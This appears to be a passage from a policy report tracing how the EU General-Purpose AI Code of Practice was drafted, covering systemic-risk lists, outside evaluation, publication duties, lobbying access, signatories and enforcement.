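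The chairs wrote the code after consulting participants, so unlike a convenor, they could keep a clause that most participants disliked. Once they had finished, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, would assess whether the code was adequate. The Commission could also approve an adequate code and give it general validity through a legal act, or write common rules of its own if the code was inadequate.

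The European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) included an opinion rating for each measure. Participants also answered interactive polls at meetings, according to the Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). However, no level of support or opposition was decisive.

The second draft contains one minor instance of consensus by absence of objection, concerning a measure that would let outside researchers test models after their release. The chairs explained that "few respondents objected" to it in the first draft, so they had concentrated on making it clearer. They evidently took the small number of objections as a reason to keep the measure, although the procedure did not require this.

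### Discrimination and other harms to rights

Under the first draft, signatories would treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over powerful models, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale illegal discrimination. They "may" also identify others, such as large-scale infringements of privacy. The chairs asked participants how the code should deal with AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

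The second draft listed five main risks, because the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. The draft kept discrimination as a main risk but put privacy violations, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images on a separate list of risks that signatories would commit to "considering".

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation with the German group LobbyControl, dates the split between mandatory and optional risks to this second draft. But the first draft had already made privacy harms optional, and the second draft's commitment to consider them is slightly firmer than the first draft's permission.

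In the third draft the chairs moved discrimination to the optional list. Google and Microsoft had asked for this, in identical wording, in confidential papers to EU member states. According to CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the chairs reasoned that such risks were better dealt with through other legislation, such as the EU's data protection rules and the AI Act's separate chapters on AI systems.

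The chairs' position has some support in the AI Act, which defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination against job applicants is not specific to those models, since a small, old model can do it too. CDT, a digital rights organisation, replied that existing law does not deal with the risks that general-purpose models pose to rights unless the code does. It also argued that some bias against speakers of a dialect can grow with a model's size, even as the model gets better at understanding the dialect, which would connect at least some discrimination to scale.

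Civil society groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to object to making protections against rights violations and child abuse material voluntary (5Rights Foundation, *Civil society's urgent warning*, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the groups also opposed leaving assessment entirely to the companies that build products on top of the models, and that eight current and former members of the European Parliament wrote to Virkkunen of their "great concern".

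Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, objected to the code's list of selected risks in its *EU AI Act*, as it had since the first draft. It wanted companies to focus on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead.

According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the final text specifies four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider wider categories of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, when deciding what else might be systemic. The civil society groups thus kept a general reference to rights, but discrimination is no longer a named risk.

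Google and Microsoft got what they wanted on this point, but their papers may not have caused the change. The companies sent the papers to governments, whose representatives met the chairs, but the chairs could have reached the same result from the Act's definition alone. Records of those meetings and dated working drafts would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Outside evaluators

The first draft committed signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing" before they released a model. The chairs asked participants when such testing would be appropriate and when it might be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

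In the second draft, the chairs reported that some participants wanted stricter requirements for outside evaluation and others wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary. Providers argued that outside evaluation was still an immature field and that assessments could be onerous. They also feared that testing before release would become a system of official approval.

The chairs kept outside assessment but limited it to particular risks. A provider would need an outside assessor for a risk if it could not show that its model added nothing to the danger from models already on the EU market, or if it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself. A provider that searched in good faith and found nobody qualified could rely on its own assessment and explain why. Providers could also disagree with an assessor's conclusions if they recorded the disagreement in their report to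 the AI Office.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the final rule requires independent evaluators to assess a model unless the provider has already shown that the model is comparably safe, or cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The provider must give evaluators adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations and to versions with the fewest safety mitigations, but these examples do not define how much access is enough.

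Under both the second draft and the final text, a company that wants to release a model far more capable than any on the market has to look for outside evaluators, even if it has an excellent testing team. The two versions differ when a model closely resembles one already shown to be safe but the company has nobody who understands biological weapons. In that case, the second draft would have required an outside assessor for that risk, but the final text does not, according to the Institute's summary.

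Participants who wanted outside evaluation to be mandatory therefore prevailed on the main point over providers that wanted it to be voluntary. The code requires it as a general rule, but the exceptions depend heavily on how the provider judges its own model and how hard it searches for outside evaluators.

### What companies publish

Each signatory writes a safety framework describing how it manages systemic risk, and a report on each model. Under the first draft, the signatory would publish both, but could remove material that would increase systemic risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit.

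Providers complained that publishing the reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. The second draft eased the requirement by letting companies publish "similar documents" instead, such as the model cards that many already release. The chairs wrote that they had eased it by allowing companies to remove sensitive commercial information, but the first draft had already allowed that in almost the same words.

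The second draft's performance indicators also included some deadlines, such as publishing a report within five days of release. The chairs dropped all the indicators from the third draft.

The chairs made a related change to when the AI Office would receive signatories' reports. The first draft had signatories send them before releasing a model. Providers worried this implied that they needed approval, so the second draft made the reports due at release. The chairs called this a clarification, but it gave the AI Office less opportunity to raise concerns before release.

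Measure 10.2 of the final chapter reduces publication further, since signatories publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that MEPs had criticised last-minute removals of public transparency in a letter.

| Matter | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
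|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | One of six listed systemic risks | One of five | Not one of the four specified risks |
| Other harms to fundamental rights | Signatories may identify them | Signatories commit to considering them | Among the wider categories to consider |
| Outside evaluators before release | "Sufficient" testing, as appropriate | For risks where the provider cannot show there is no added danger, or lacks expertise | Unless the model is comparably safe or no evaluator can be secured |
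| Publication | Frameworks and model reports, with removals | Frameworks, and reports or similar documents, with removals | Summaries, where necessary for systemic risk |

The text moved towards what providers wanted on discrimination and publication, but the record on outside evaluators is more mixed. CAIDP, a policy group that belonged to three of the working groups, had already complained that the third draft was moving away from transparency and the protection of fundamental rights.

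### The dispute over privileged access

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The AI Office had announced this at the start, saying the code was mainly for them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the workshops gave these companies a structural advantage. Fifteen of those reportedly invited, nearly half, were US companies.

About 350 other organisations had to rely on larger meetings and written comments. Participants submitted questions on a platform where others could vote for the questions they preferred, and the AI Office usually considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves. The secretary general of the European Writers Council asked for a full list of participants but did not receive one. She wrote down the names on the screen and looked them up afterwards to find possible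 allies.

Civil society groups got a dedicated workshop only after the third draft, when the European Commission (2025) said the chairs planned to invite them and companies that build on the models. By then the AI Office had scheduled its fourth round of workshops for model providers. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a free-expression group, said the organisers told civil society groups that only minor changes were still possible.

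Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in a January 2025 meeting that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Both complaints can be true, because civil society had more people in the process while developers had more direct contact with the code's authors. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society.

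The official documents confirm that the separate workshops took place. Other parts of the investigation depend on interviews, some anonymous, conducted by groups that campaign against corporate lobbying. For example, the AI Office promised to share minutes of the provider workshops with all participants, but the investigators' sources said it had not. If they are right, other participants had no official way to learn of the providers' objections and respond to them.

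The two groups also criticised Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, the consultants who supported the AI Office. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award, Intellera belonged to a company that works with several model providers, and the Centre's paying members included large technology companies. According to the investigators' sources, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. An objection could therefore be weakened, even unintentionally, before a chair read it.

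Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could still be a political problem. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), the groups said the Commission had not responded to their concerns.

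Access became more contentious near the end, when the text was no longer open to general comment. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given privileged access to a few leading US companies. In the letter that Andrews reported, MEPs also complained that providers had seen the final draft when Parliament had not. However, the co-chairs of Parliament's AI Act working group endorsed the final code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* (2025).

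### The complaint that the code went too far

Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Google and Microsoft also argued that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, warned of overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules. Euronews (2025) reported that the US government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in opposition.

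The Commission replied in its Q&A that the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps providers meet the ones they already have. This is legally correct, since a company may comply in another way. But a company that does so might reasonably expect the AI Office to compare its practices with the code, so the objection to a particular clause could matter even to a company that never signs.

The chairs answered many of the providers' complaints with the changes described above. Commenting on the final text in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. The groups that had lost the argument over discrimination would probably disagree with Virkkunen's description of the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, which AI,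 Data & Analytics Network reported in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Signing, refusing and signing in part

Providers could still refuse to sign the finished code. By September 2026, the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

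xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It therefore has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. It had called the copyright provisions an overreach. Copyright was also where companies had pushed back hardest during the drafting, according to one of Corporate Europe Observatory's sources.

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. This is an unusually clear objection, because Meta had the finished text, gave its reasons and accepted the consequences. A company's absence from the list of signatories is harder to interpret when the company has said nothing. Apple was reportedly invited to the provider workshops and is not on the list either, but it may have decided that it did not need the code.

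A signature is also imperfect evidence of agreement. Google signed the code after criticising the draft in its lobbying papers and casting doubt on whether it would take part. Signatories get a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, and the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A company that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for that chapter. A provider may therefore sign a text it dislikes because not signing would be worse, much as a government may vote yes in the Council after losing an argument.

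Providers could refuse to sign the code, which gave them influence while the chairs were still writing it. Meta's chief lobbyist had warned that the company would not sign without significant changes. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the providers stayed away, so the chairs had to offer enough to get them to sign.

Civil society groups could make no equivalent threat. When Reporters Without Borders walked out over the risks to reliable information, the drafting continued, as the US facial recognition talks had without the privacy groups. Other organisations stayed because they feared an even weaker text, so their participation did not show that they approved of the code. One representative still worried that their presence helped the AI Office to "rubber stamp" the result.

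### Enforcement and revision

The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

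In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

The same newsletter describes an open letter from three policy organisations, two MEPs and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They called for full enforcement of the Act and the code, if necessary by fining companies or removing models from the market. They also wanted the EU to become able to check providers' claims itself, because the most demanding obligations rely on what providers declare about themselves. The exceptions to outside evaluation therefore matter more, since a provider that relies on an exception is again the main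 source of evidence about its own model.

Signatories now have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Companies that refused to sign may have less influence over how the AI Office and the signatories interpret vague clauses. Civil society groups, which could not sign, may also have less influence.

The AI Office has to review the code at least every two years. Counting from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. The chairs recommended regular reviews with input from independent experts and others, but these need not be as thorough as the original nine months of drafting. They also wanted a way to make emergency changes. A lighter procedure would make the code easier to keep up to date but give participants less time to find problems.

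The chairs had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the systemic risk rules. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold. Otherwise, the rules could apply to many companies whose circumstances the chairs had not considered.

### The code on marking AI-generated content

A later code covers the marking and labelling of AI-generated content, such as realistic fake videos. Independent experts again led the drafting, with one working group for companies that provide generative systems and another for organisations that use them. According to the Commission's Q&A, this code concerns what people see when a system produces or alters content, while the general-purpose code concerns the models and the information their providers give to regulators and other companies.

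The marking code has over eight times as many signatories as the general-purpose code, but many more organisations had a reason to sign it, because far more offer or use generative systems than develop general-purpose models. The difference in signatories is therefore not evidence that the marking code's drafting produced wider agreement. It would be better to compare the share of eligible organisations that signed each code and the reasons the others gave for refusing.
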